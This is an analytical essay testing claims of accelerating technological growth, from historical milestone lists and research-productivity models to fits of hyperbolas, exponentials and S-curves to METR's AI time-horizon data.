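Neither side has a rule for counting AI advances, so those of 2023 to 2026 don't test the two readings as well as they should. Someone who favours the hyperbola can find an advance to match each of its four dates. A neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, and AI solved a string of well-known open problems in mathematics in 2026. A sceptic can count none of these, on the grounds that they are all consequences of the transistor, which is already on the list under 1950.

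Modis can count them as one milestone, because his milestones are clusters of achievements. He suggests that the one due in 2033 might combine advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering with a human mission to Mars. If AI's recent advances belong to that cluster, they support the logistic curve, though they are several years early. The same events can therefore support either a runaway acceleration or the start of a slowdown, depending on whether the person compiling the list counts them as four milestones or one.

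The claim that no milestone has appeared since 1995 has the same weakness. Modis compiled the original list from thirteen sources but did not repeat that survey for later years. He also cannot argue that recent events are too fresh to judge, because his 2002 list included the internet and the human genome, which he dated to only five years before 2000.

### What the method builds in

No list can contain an event from the future, so the gap after each event can be no longer than the time from that event to the present. Anyone covering the period from the first stars to the internet in 28 entries must also leave out almost everything, and it is natural to give the last billion years, the last million and the last thousand a fair share each. Three or four entries for every tenfold step towards the present are enough to produce Korotayev's hyperbola.

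Chance alone can produce a good hyperbolic fit. Suppose each new entry falls at random between 10% and 90% of the way from the previous entry to a fixed end date. The rate of new entries then stays within a factor of ten of 1/(time left), while the time left shrinks by a factor of about 100 million over the list. A hyperbola would explain about 99% of the variation, so an R² of 0.999 is much less impressive than it sounds.

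Still, the real lists are more regular than that. In Modis's list, every gap takes up between 34% and 75% of the time left. Some of this regularity may come from his averaging, since merging neighbouring events removes short gaps. A compiler who notices a long gap will probably also look for an event to fill it.

The fit uses only the dates of the events. In the version of the list that Korotayev analysed, people learned to start fires 19,200 years ago and invented agriculture 11,000 years ago. The list in Modis swaps these two dates. Korotayev, who also saw agriculture dated to 19,200 years ago in an earlier version, considers the swap a misprint. It doesn't change any of the curves. Panov allows his dates to move by up to 30% and acknowledges that there is no exact method for choosing the events.

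The agreement between the two lists is the best argument for the hyperbola, but the lists are less independent than they appear from their bibliographies. Several of Panov's early entries are the starts of geological eras and periods, which geologists divide more finely towards the present because younger rocks survive better. For human history, Panov followed the periods used by the historian Igor Diakonov and by Kapitza. Both, as Panov notes, had already concluded that history accelerates, and Diakonov had written of a coming "singularity of history". The values 2.054 and 1.886 are close mostly because the lists are similar in length. A list with twice as many milestones over the same span would give about 3.5.

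The two singularity dates also don't confirm each other. Moving the singularity by a century changes the time between it and each of the twenty oldest milestones in Korotayev's version of Modis's list by at most about 2%, so the date depends almost entirely on the last half-dozen events. Panov's list has given singularities in 2004, 2016 and 2027, depending on who fitted it and how. Bellina and colleagues, who obtained the 2016 date, stress that the result depends strongly on where the data end. For Modis's list they found 2058, give or take 18 years, which becomes 2038 once the starting point is corrected. Korotayev attributes much of the match with von Foerster's date to coincidence. He also notes that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated that the singularity of human history would come in 1921, or in 2025 by a second method.

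The acceleration is still real. Life consisted of microbes for well over a billion years, and clearly more than that has happened in the last thousand years. But this is clear without a fitted curve, and the lists add little reliable information about the shape of the acceleration or its end.

### Innovations per head

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) used a much longer list and raised the opposite worry. Huebner took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number of events in each year by world population and fitted a bell-shaped curve, adjusted for population growth. The curve peaks in 1873. He concluded that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. He offered the limits of the human brain as another possible explanation for the decline.

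This list, too, divides recent events finely, with 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner points out, correctly, that deleting such minor entries would make the decline steeper, so the bias that helps to produce the milestone hyperbolas works against his conclusion. Another bias favours his conclusion, because a historian writing in 2004 could not yet know which work of the 1990s would turn out to matter.

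The larger problem is that Huebner divides by population, which measures how inventive the average person is, whereas the pace of change depends on the total number of events. His fitted curve falls from about 16 events a year per billion people in 1873 to about 6 in 2000, but over the same period the total rises from a little over 20 events a year to about 36. The world was changing faster even though the average person contributed less. The decline per person is a real finding about how hard innovation has become, but it is little help in predicting when progress will stop.

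To estimate the limit, Huebner extended the curve into the future, where the yearly total also falls. The extended curve gives only about 22 important developments across all of science and technology in 2026. If a historian of science listed all 32 well-known mathematical problems that djbinder counted as resolved within six months, those alone would exceed that number. Huebner did name AI among the inventions that might reverse the decline.

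Huebner's second series, patents granted per American resident, peaked in 1916. The futurist John Smart replied that newer figures showed patents per head back at 95% of the peak, as Reason (2005) reports. Since patents measure activity more than results, neither the fall nor the recovery proves much. Smart's more interesting objection is that much progress now takes place inside existing products, where nobody records it as an event. In Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a reprint of a New Scientist article, Smart accepts Huebner's finding but says that innovation is passing out of human hands and out of sight. This may well be true, but if lists of milestones miss the most important progress, they can't show acceleration either.

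*Inventive processes in nature*, a later paper, counts inventions per head but changes its counting rule partway through. The first seven points come from a timeline of historic inventions. The last two come from patents, on the assumption that 2% of applications see any real use. If the true share were 4%, those two points would double.

### What would make a list evidence

Anyone using milestones as evidence should write down the rule for what counts before looking for events. An event might count, for example, if within 50 years it changed how at least a tenth of the people then alive got their food, energy or information. Other rules would be just as defensible, and this one cannot cover events from before humans existed, such as the first flowering plants, which is a reason to leave them out. Under this rule, the spread of AI assistants would probably count once, however many models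 companies released, and the solution of a famous mathematical problem would count only if it led to something that many people use.

Several people should then apply the rule separately, without knowing which curve anyone hopes to find. If they disagree about half the events, the differences between their fitted curves show how much the result depends on who compiled the list. They should also publish the rule and the forecasts together, so that nobody can wait until 2033 to decide which events count.

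Historians could run a quicker test by applying the same rule to encyclopedias and world histories published around 1800, 1850 and 1900, then fitting a hyperbola to each list. If the acceleration is real, the fitted curves should all give roughly the same date for the singularity. If each curve gives a date soon after its own books were printed, the hyperbola comes from the way people remember the past.

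## Looking for a mechanism: what would sustain a hyperbola and what would bend it

Neither lists of milestones nor computing records settle the shape of growth, so a forecaster also has to ask what drives it. World population stopped following a hyperbola when higher incomes stopped leading families to have more children, and no curve fitted to earlier data showed that this would happen. In computing and AI, the equivalent link is that better technology leads to more research. Growth can stay hyperbolic only if that link remains strong enough to offset the rising difficulty of each new improvement.

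### The feedback equation

Let A be the level of technology, such as calculations per dollar. The simplest feedback law is

dA/dt = cA^p,

where c sets the speed and p is the 1 + e of the earlier growth law. As before, growth is hyperbolic if p is above 1 and exponential if p equals 1. If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate, cA^(p−1), falls as technology improves, but there is still no ceiling. With p = 0.5 and initial growth of 10% a year, technology quadruples in 20 years, by which time it is growing at 5% a year. An S-curve needs some further brake.

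Economists usually build p from parts, using an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β).

R is research effort, from people or machines, and δ is a constant. λ is at most 1, because twice as many researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If better technology also adds research effort, so that R grows in proportion to A^η, then

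p = 1 + λη − β.

Growth is hyperbolic if λη is larger than β, meaning that the extra research an improvement makes possible outweighs the extra difficulty of the next one. If technology adds no research effort, η is zero and any positive β puts p below 1.

A straight line on a logarithmic plot doesn't show that p equals 1. If companies increase their number of researchers by a constant percentage each year, technology can grow exponentially for decades with p well below 1, but its growth will slow when the number of researchers grows more slowly.

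### How fast research gets harder

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a continuous rate of 35% a year. The research effort needed to keep up this pace rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

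These declines don't rule out a hyperbola, because β measures the added difficulty relative to the progress made, and chips improved enormously. Bloom and colleagues put β at about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy. After each doubling of the technology, a further 1% of progress takes about 15% more research effort than before for chips and 8.6 times as much for the economy.

If each doubling of chip performance had also doubled the effort going into chip research, then with λ = 1, p would have been 1.8, a strong hyperbola. But better chips did not produce engineers, so companies had to hire them. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, a β of 0.2 would have halved the growth rate with every five doublings. The first case is also too favourable to a hyperbola because it treats research as labour alone, whereas Moore's law, as Ord points out, also needed increasing amounts of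 capital.

### Models of AI improving AI

AI could close the feedback loop that stayed open for chips, since a program that does research can run in as many copies as the available computers allow. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) works out a very simple case. AI improves exponentially as long as humans do the engineering. Once it is as capable as its engineers, it replaces them, and its growth rate is then proportional to its own level, so p = 2. For illustration, Kendiukhov sets human intelligence at 100 times the level of AI and lets AI double every 18 months, the assumed pace of processors. AI catches up after about ten years, and the singularity follows 2.2 years later. A tenfold error in the figure of 100 would move the date by only five years.

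The assumption that ideas never get harder to find (β = 0) matters much more. For the same growth at the takeover, the last stage takes 2.2 years if β is 0, 2.7 years if it is 0.2, and 43 years if it is 0.95. If β is 1 or more, there is no singularity. Kendiukhov also shows that we cannot infer from today's exponential growth what will happen after the takeover, because any assumed relation between the engineer's intelligence and the speed of progress can fit the present rate with a suitable constant.

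In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to estimate the missing part from data. Efficiency here means the research work that AI does per unit of computing power. Doubling efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research, so η = 1. The loop then speeds up if each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency. AI efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort.

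Tadepalli compares this with estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The last two rows of the table follow from Bloom and colleagues' values of β, with λ = 1.

| Technology | Doublings per doubling of research effort | 95% interval or range |
|---|---|---|
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
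| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Transistors per chip | about 5 | – |
| US economy | about 0.3 | – |

Most central estimates for AI software are slightly above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. A value of 1.07 would produce a very slow explosion. If AI took over all the research today at the current rate of progress, and λ were 1, the singularity would be about 17 years away. After ten years, efficiency would already have to be more than a million times today's level, so the loop could easily reach some other limit first.

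The estimate of efficiency growth is also weak. Tadepalli combines four sources. The most relevant, based on the prices of openly available models, gives 3.2-fold growth a year. At the other extreme, researchers who retrained older AI designs found that most of the gains from 2012 to 2023 appear only when computing power grows too. With computing power held fixed, efficiency rose by about 9% a year. In a loop under that constraint, this would mean only 0.1 doublings per doubling of effort.

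Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which Tadepalli acknowledges may be one of the biggest bottlenecks. A rough calculation suggests that this omission matters a great deal. Suppose that experiments count as much as staff and computing power for them grew four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for the training of leading models. Total research effort then grew faster than staff numbers did, and the figure of 1.07 falls to about 0.8. This assumes that efficiency gains also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If they don't, the figure falls to about 0.4. On present evidence, AI software could be on either side of the line.

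### New things from old ones

A combinatorial model can produce a hyperbola without any explicit growth in the number or skill of researchers. If inventors make new things by combining old ones, every invention adds material for later ones. N inventions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 inventions form about half a million pairs and 2,000 form about two million. If a fixed fraction a of these pairs yields something new each year, then

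dN/dt = aN(N − 1)/2 ≈ (a/2)N².

This is the feedback equation with p = 2.

Bellina and colleagues start from a general rule that counts combinations of every size, then choose which sizes matter in each case. For world population they choose pairs, because reproduction takes two people. This choice is hard to accept. The number of possible couples grows with the square of the population, but people don't have children with everyone they could meet, so births rise roughly in proportion to population. Kremer's loop between people and ideas is a better justification for the same equation.

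For historical milestones, they count combinations of any number of earlier milestones. M milestones form 2^M − 1 combinations. Large combinations should be harder to realise, so a combination of i milestones gets a weight of α^i, where α is between 0 and 1. The weights add up to (1 + α)^M − 1, and for large M

dM/dt ≈ v(1 + α)^M,

where v sets the timescale. Each new milestone therefore multiplies the rate by 1 + α. The rate follows a hyperbola, while the number of milestones rises only with the logarithm of 1/(time left). The fitted α is 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's, so each milestone speeds up the arrival of the next by 67% or 84%.

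The formula reproduces both lists, but so would any process that shortens each gap by a constant factor, so the good fit isn't evidence that combination is the cause. The mechanism also makes little sense for the distant past, because the model treats the extinction of the dinosaurs, which is on Modis's list, as an ingredient that could combine with the wheel.

The singularity disappears from Bellina and colleagues' model when growth happens in discrete steps. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows each year by a tenth of its square. If it grows continuously, it follows the hyperbola 1/(1 − 0.1t) and goes to infinity in year 10. If it grows in yearly steps, it reaches only 6.1 in year 10, about 16,000 in year 15, and a number with more than 100 digits in year 20.

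Bellina and colleagues conclude that the date of a singularity has practically nothing to do with when growth will slow down, because their equations contain no limiting factor. They are right that their equations can't identify the cause of a slowdown, but a formula that soon predicts more inventions than there are atoms in the universe must fail before it reaches that number, with or without a singularity.

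Solé and colleagues add one limiting factor, the ageing of inventions. In one version, the chance that inventors reuse an invention falls as a power γ of its age, measured by the number of inventions made since. If each new invention combines k old ones, then p = k(1 − γ). When k = 2, growth is hyperbolic only if γ is below one half. When k is larger, growth can remain hyperbolic with faster ageing.

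In the other version, the chance that an invention is reused falls exponentially with its age. Inventors then effectively draw on a pool of recent inventions that stops growing, so the number of new inventions per year levels off and the total rises in a straight line. Early growth still looks hyperbolic because nearly every invention is recent at first. In the paper's example, yearly output reaches 90% of its maximum once the total passes about 1.5 million. The United States issued its 1.5 millionth patent in 1924 and now grants more than seven times as many a year as it did then, so real patents can't lose their usefulness that fast.

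Even without ageing, someone has to try out the combinations. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that there will eventually be far more possible ideas than anyone has the resources to develop. From then on, growth depends on research effort, so the combinatorial mechanism also depends on η and β.

### Steps that take time

A feedback loop also takes time to complete. An AI system has to design its successor, and someone has to train and test the successor before it can take over the research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that whether a singularity is possible depends on it. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and each brings a finite improvement. A singularity therefore requires generation times that shrink towards zero quickly enough to add up to a finite total.

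The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI does all the research that keeps Moore's law going. When computers become twice as fast, the AI researchers do too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and the series ends in a singularity after four years.

Now suppose that no cycle can take less than three months. The first four doublings still arrive after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, but speed then doubles every three months, which is exponential growth of 16-fold a year. Later, growth slows as computers approach some ceiling, making the whole curve S-shaped. Ord considers this a plausible course for AI, with slow exponential growth under human researchers, a period of acceleration, much faster exponential growth and finally a plateau. The faster phase is exponential only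 if each cycle improves AI by the same percentage. If the percentage keeps rising, growth remains superexponential even with cycles of fixed length, as in the yearly steps above.

Some cycles are much shorter than others. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, while better methods for training the model itself take months and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines may take decades. Ord expects the quick cycles to run out of improvements soon if the slow ones don't advance. This seems likely, but nobody has measured how much of AI progress depends on each cycle.

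### Physical limits, scarce tasks and money

Energy has limited computing less than one might expect. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimates that the energy needed for one calculation fell by a factor of about ten trillion between ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s, and a modern desktop. But the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that there is a floor, because erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. If one calculation erases a thousand bits, Nordhaus's desktop was still about 2.6 million times above that floor, which leaves room for about 21 doublings in calculations per joule.

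At one doubling every two and a half years, 21 doublings would take about half a century, but in Solomonoff's example they would all happen within four years. If growth is hyperbolic, a physical ceiling can be far away in performance but close in time. Growth may also stop well below the physical ceiling. Ord lists the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data as possible ceilings. The limits of training data could leave an AI system excellent at some tasks and poor at others.

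Tasks that only people can do may slow AI research long before it reaches a physical limit. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that can replace one another only to a limited extent. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if tasks cannot replace one another at all. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited computing power can raise research output at most to

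1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the human researchers could do alone. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, automating half the tasks allows an increase of up to sixfold, and automating 90% allows about 370-fold. If σ is 0, the limits are only twofold and tenfold.

The human share of tasks must therefore keep shrinking for the acceleration to last. Tadepalli infers how fast it shrinks from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, which record how long a task takes a skilled person and whether AI can do it. Each doubling of research effort raises the limit on output by an estimated 3.45 doublings (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and one would be enough to sustain the acceleration. The method assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, so it would count a short task that requires rare judgement as automated too early.

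An explosion needs enough growth in both efficiency and automation. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker one in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model assumes that some human tasks always remain, so it does not cover fully automated research.

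More spending on computers can speed up research even if the technology improves slowly, but not for long. Suppose AI spending starts at 1% of world output and grows by 50% a year, while output grows by 3%. After about twelve years, AI spending would equal the whole of world output. Spending growth would have to slow well before then unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

### Is computing lifting the whole economy?

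Nordhaus tested whether this has begun. Production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information, so cheap computing can transform growth only if it can replace enough of the other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, businesses spend a growing share of their money on computers and software as these improve, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, they spend a growing share on the scarce inputs, which limit growth.

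In one of Nordhaus's simulations, labour is constant, information capital (computers and software) improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth stays modest for decades, then goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. In the model's late stage, the growth rate rises exponentially, so output follows roughly a double exponential. Nordhaus uses "singularity" for the year in which economic growth passes 20%.

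He applied six tests to American data, mostly up to about 2014.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result in 2017 | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | ambiguous | no longer tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | negative | neutral |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | positive, but about a century away | strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | negative | no longer tracked |
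| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | positive, but over a century away | mild to strong evidence |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | negative | no longer tracked |

Productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Capital's share of income had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace, it would reach 80% around 2100, and growth in Nordhaus's simulation passes 20% at that level. He concluded that the singularity was not near, in a paper later published as Nordhaus (2021).

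The negative results are good evidence that no acceleration had begun by 2014. The dates are much weaker evidence, because Nordhaus calculated them by extending slow trends in a straight line, whereas in his own model the event arrives through acceleration. An observer in the early decades of his simulation would also have seen little unusual.

The 2026 column comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which keeps three of the six tests and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. As of 1 July 2026, two of its 12 indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall, and growth in output and productivity showed no break from the past.

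Even the two strong results, for capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are not signs of acceleration. Both indicators kept rising at their old pace, and they reached the top category because the lab compares recent values with a simulated range centred on the trend's level in 2010. The lab deliberately counts persistent trends as evidence, but they also fit steady growth.

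Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the more optimistic view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because businesses had begun to benefit from earlier investment in AI. New technologies often take time to raise productivity, since firms first have to reorganise their work. But one good year is weak evidence, and even a lasting move to somewhat faster growth would be a single step, whereas a hyperbola requires the growth rate to keep rising.

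### What would show that p is above or below 1

The clearest evidence would come from an AI company that kept its staff and computing power constant for a while, used each new model to improve the next, and recorded how long each doubling of efficiency took. Over that range, p would be above 1 if each doubling took less time than the last, and below 1 if each took more. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill called for experiments on this question.

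Without such an experiment, researchers have to separate the feedback from the growth in hiring and spending. They also need precise data. With other inputs constant, a tenfold improvement raises the growth rate by 26% if p is 1.1 and lowers it by 21% if p is 0.9. Estimates of efficiency growth in the sources that Tadepalli combined range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year, so a difference of this size would be too small to detect.

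A constant speed-up does not by itself make growth hyperbolic. If AI makes research ten times as fast and the factor stays at ten, a decade of progress fits into one year, but only c changes. The speed-ups that AI companies report are therefore relevant to p only if they keep growing from one generation of models to the next.

Generation times might give an earlier signal. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report them, especially for the main stages of training. If generation times stop shrinking while each generation brings the same percentage improvement, growth has become exponential, however fast it is. Tracking the hours that people still spend on AI research would also be useful. If AI takes over more tasks but new models don't arrive sooner or bring larger improvements, the remaining human work is probably the bottleneck.

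The choice of scale can change the value of p. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players, which gives p = 0. But Elo is logarithmic, so the odds that a program beats a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, which gives p = 1. For AI research, the natural scale is the amount of research that a fixed set of computers can do, because that is the quantity that feeds back into the loop.

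## Fitting curves to the length of task AI can do

Outsiders can't see how much research an AI company's computers do, so most forecasts of AI progress start from tests of finished models. The most contested of these measures is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Using much the same data, forecasters have fitted an exponential, a hyperbola that reached infinity in November 2025, and an S-curve whose fastest growth ended in June 2025.

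### From task results to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. An AI agent then tries each task about six times. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

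ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, α is higher for more capable AI systems, and β sets how much harder a task becomes when its length doubles. The time horizon is the length at which p is one half, so its logarithm is α/β. This logistic curve is a function of task length, not calendar time, so it does not assume that progress has a ceiling.

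If an AI system has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.6, it succeeds on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of 4-hour tasks. It reaches 80% success only on tasks of 12 minutes or less. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, since AI agents usually finish much faster than people do. An AI's chance of success can also differ widely between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

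METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line. Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so nothing in the first step forces growth to look exponential. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, gives these doubling times:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
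|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The new series still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023.)

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later. Superexponential growth would produce this pattern, but so would two exponentials joined at a break. Part of the recent speed comes from the choice of tasks. With the new set of tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the line since 2023 steeper even though no model had changed. METR considers the new set better overall but says it probably measures a slightly different quantity.

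### How a horizon could become infinite

An infinite time horizon, unlike an infinite population, could describe something real. An AI system that could do everything a skilled person can do might succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calls this a good argument that horizons will eventually grow superexponentially (METR, 2026).

Suppose a task is a chain of steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI system that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693. The horizon, meaning the number of steps a system has an even chance of completing, is therefore roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. If the error rate falls by the same percentage every year, the horizon grows exponentially. If it falls by the same amount every year, it reaches zero on a particular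 date, and the horizon follows a hyperbola until then. If some mistakes can't be eliminated, the horizon levels off. This model is crude, because real agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, and it gives no reason to favour one of the curves in advance.

The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts. Kwa points to a well-known forecasting model in which changing one parameter, how quickly successive doublings get easier, can move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. He adds that there is little data for estimating this parameter.

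### The hyperbola that seemed to win

Soon after METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a forecaster writing online fitted a hyperbola to the horizons of the leading models:

H = A/(t₁ − t)^q.

H is the horizon, t₁ is the date of the singularity, A sets the scale, and q is 1/e in the notation of the earlier growth law. The forecaster tried several values of q and got a different date for each.

| q | Date of the singularity |
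|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The fit kept improving until q reached 40, where e is only 0.025 and the curve is almost an exponential. The forecaster nevertheless limited q to 3, and that choice largely determined the date of the singularity. One reason for the limit was that similar exponents in physics are usually close to 1. The other was that the singularity ought to come within a few months of the first month-long tasks, on the theory that a model able to do those could do any mental work. The forecaster credited that theory to Nikola Jurkovic, who replied that he had not meant it.

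The case for any hyperbola was that it appeared to fit much better than an exponential. With q = 2, its total squared error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for the exponential. A critic then read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola by minimising errors in the horizons, but fitted the exponential by minimising errors in their logarithms. It then scored both curves on their errors in the horizons, which only the hyperbola had been fitted to minimise.

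Whether a curve is fitted to raw horizons or to their logarithms matters because horizons range from seconds to hours. Suppose a curve is 20% too low for both a model with a 2-minute horizon and one with a 2-hour horizon. The two errors are equal in logarithms, but in minutes they are 0.4 and 24, and once squared, the second counts 3,600 times as much as the first. A fit to raw values therefore follows the newest models closely and is barely affected by the old ones, while a fit to logarithms gives old and new models equal weight and can be off by hours for the newest.

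The critic refitted the curves both ways.

| Curve | Fitted to | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | raw values | 0.21 |
| Exponential | raw values | 0.107 |
| Hyperbola | logarithms | about 6.9 |
| Exponential | logarithms | 1.29 |

The exponential did better in both comparisons, and the forecaster accepted the correction and amended the analysis. Logarithms are probably the better choice for this series because a least-squares fit works best when the errors are of similar size. METR's estimates have usually been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, for short and long horizons alike, so their errors are similar in size on a log scale.

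The correction removed the evidence for the hyperbola but did not establish that growth is exponential. The critic also fitted a double exponential, which predicts much faster growth, and its error was nearly the same as the exponential's. An S-curve, which predicts much slower growth, had a lower error, helped by an extra parameter. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reached a similar result with a more careful method. Moss modelled whether AI systems succeeded at individual tasks and let their ability follow one of four paths over time. All four fitted about equally well.

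| Path of the time horizon | First month-long task (central estimate) |
|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 |
| Accelerating, power law | January 2028 |
| Accelerating, quadratic | November 2027 |
| Levelling off | almost never |

Moss also tried a model with a singularity, starting with a range of plausible dates for it and using the data to narrow that range. The range hardly changed, so the data held almost no information about when a singularity would come, or whether there would be one.

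### What later models did to the dates

The first date passed on 6 November 2025. Thirteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR put its horizon at just under three hours. The other hyperbolas lasted longer. The table compares them with an exponential that doubles every 137 days, which the critic fitted to raw values. The forecasts are calculated from the fitted constants. The measured horizons come from METR, and those for the two latest models also come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

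| Model | Measured, in hours (95% interval) | Exponential | Hyperbola, q = 2 | Hyperbola, q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2.9 (1.4–6.9) | 3.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 (1.8–21) | 3.9 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 (5.3–66) | 5.6 | 21 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | at least 16 (8.5–55) | 6.8 | about 60 | 15 |

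By March 2026, the hyperbola with q = 3 was a much better forecast than the exponential. Anyone checking then could reasonably have thought it was right, despite the mistake in the original comparison. But it also predicted that models would manage month-long tasks, or 167 working hours, by late July, and tasks of any length by 15 November, two days after von Foerster's date for world population. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Leading public models could then do tasks of about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The exponential gives 24 hours for that day, too low by less than a factor of two.

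The hyperbola's forecasts were therefore useful for about seven months, but they became impossible soon afterwards because the singularity was only fifteen months ahead. With population, by contrast, the growth rate showed that the hyperbola was failing decades before the singularity.

Forecasters who extended METR's trend were too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. By early March, when Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, she considered her forecast much too conservative.

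### The S-curve with its midpoint in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani, of the Wharton School, drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had also considered an S-curve, but had found an inflection point only in the distant future.

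OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. The curve's inflection point, at half its ceiling, fell between the two, so the curve levelled off at roughly three and a half hours.

The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But this comparison repeats the mistake of the previous summer. Ge and his co-authors fitted the S-curve to raw horizons, while METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms, and the score measures errors in raw horizons, which favours the S-curve. Ge and his co-authors point this out and call the comparison unfair. They also acknowledge that they scored all the curves on the data used to fit them. These caveats remove most of the statistical case for the S-curve, leaving the paper's more modest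 claim that a plateau was plausible.

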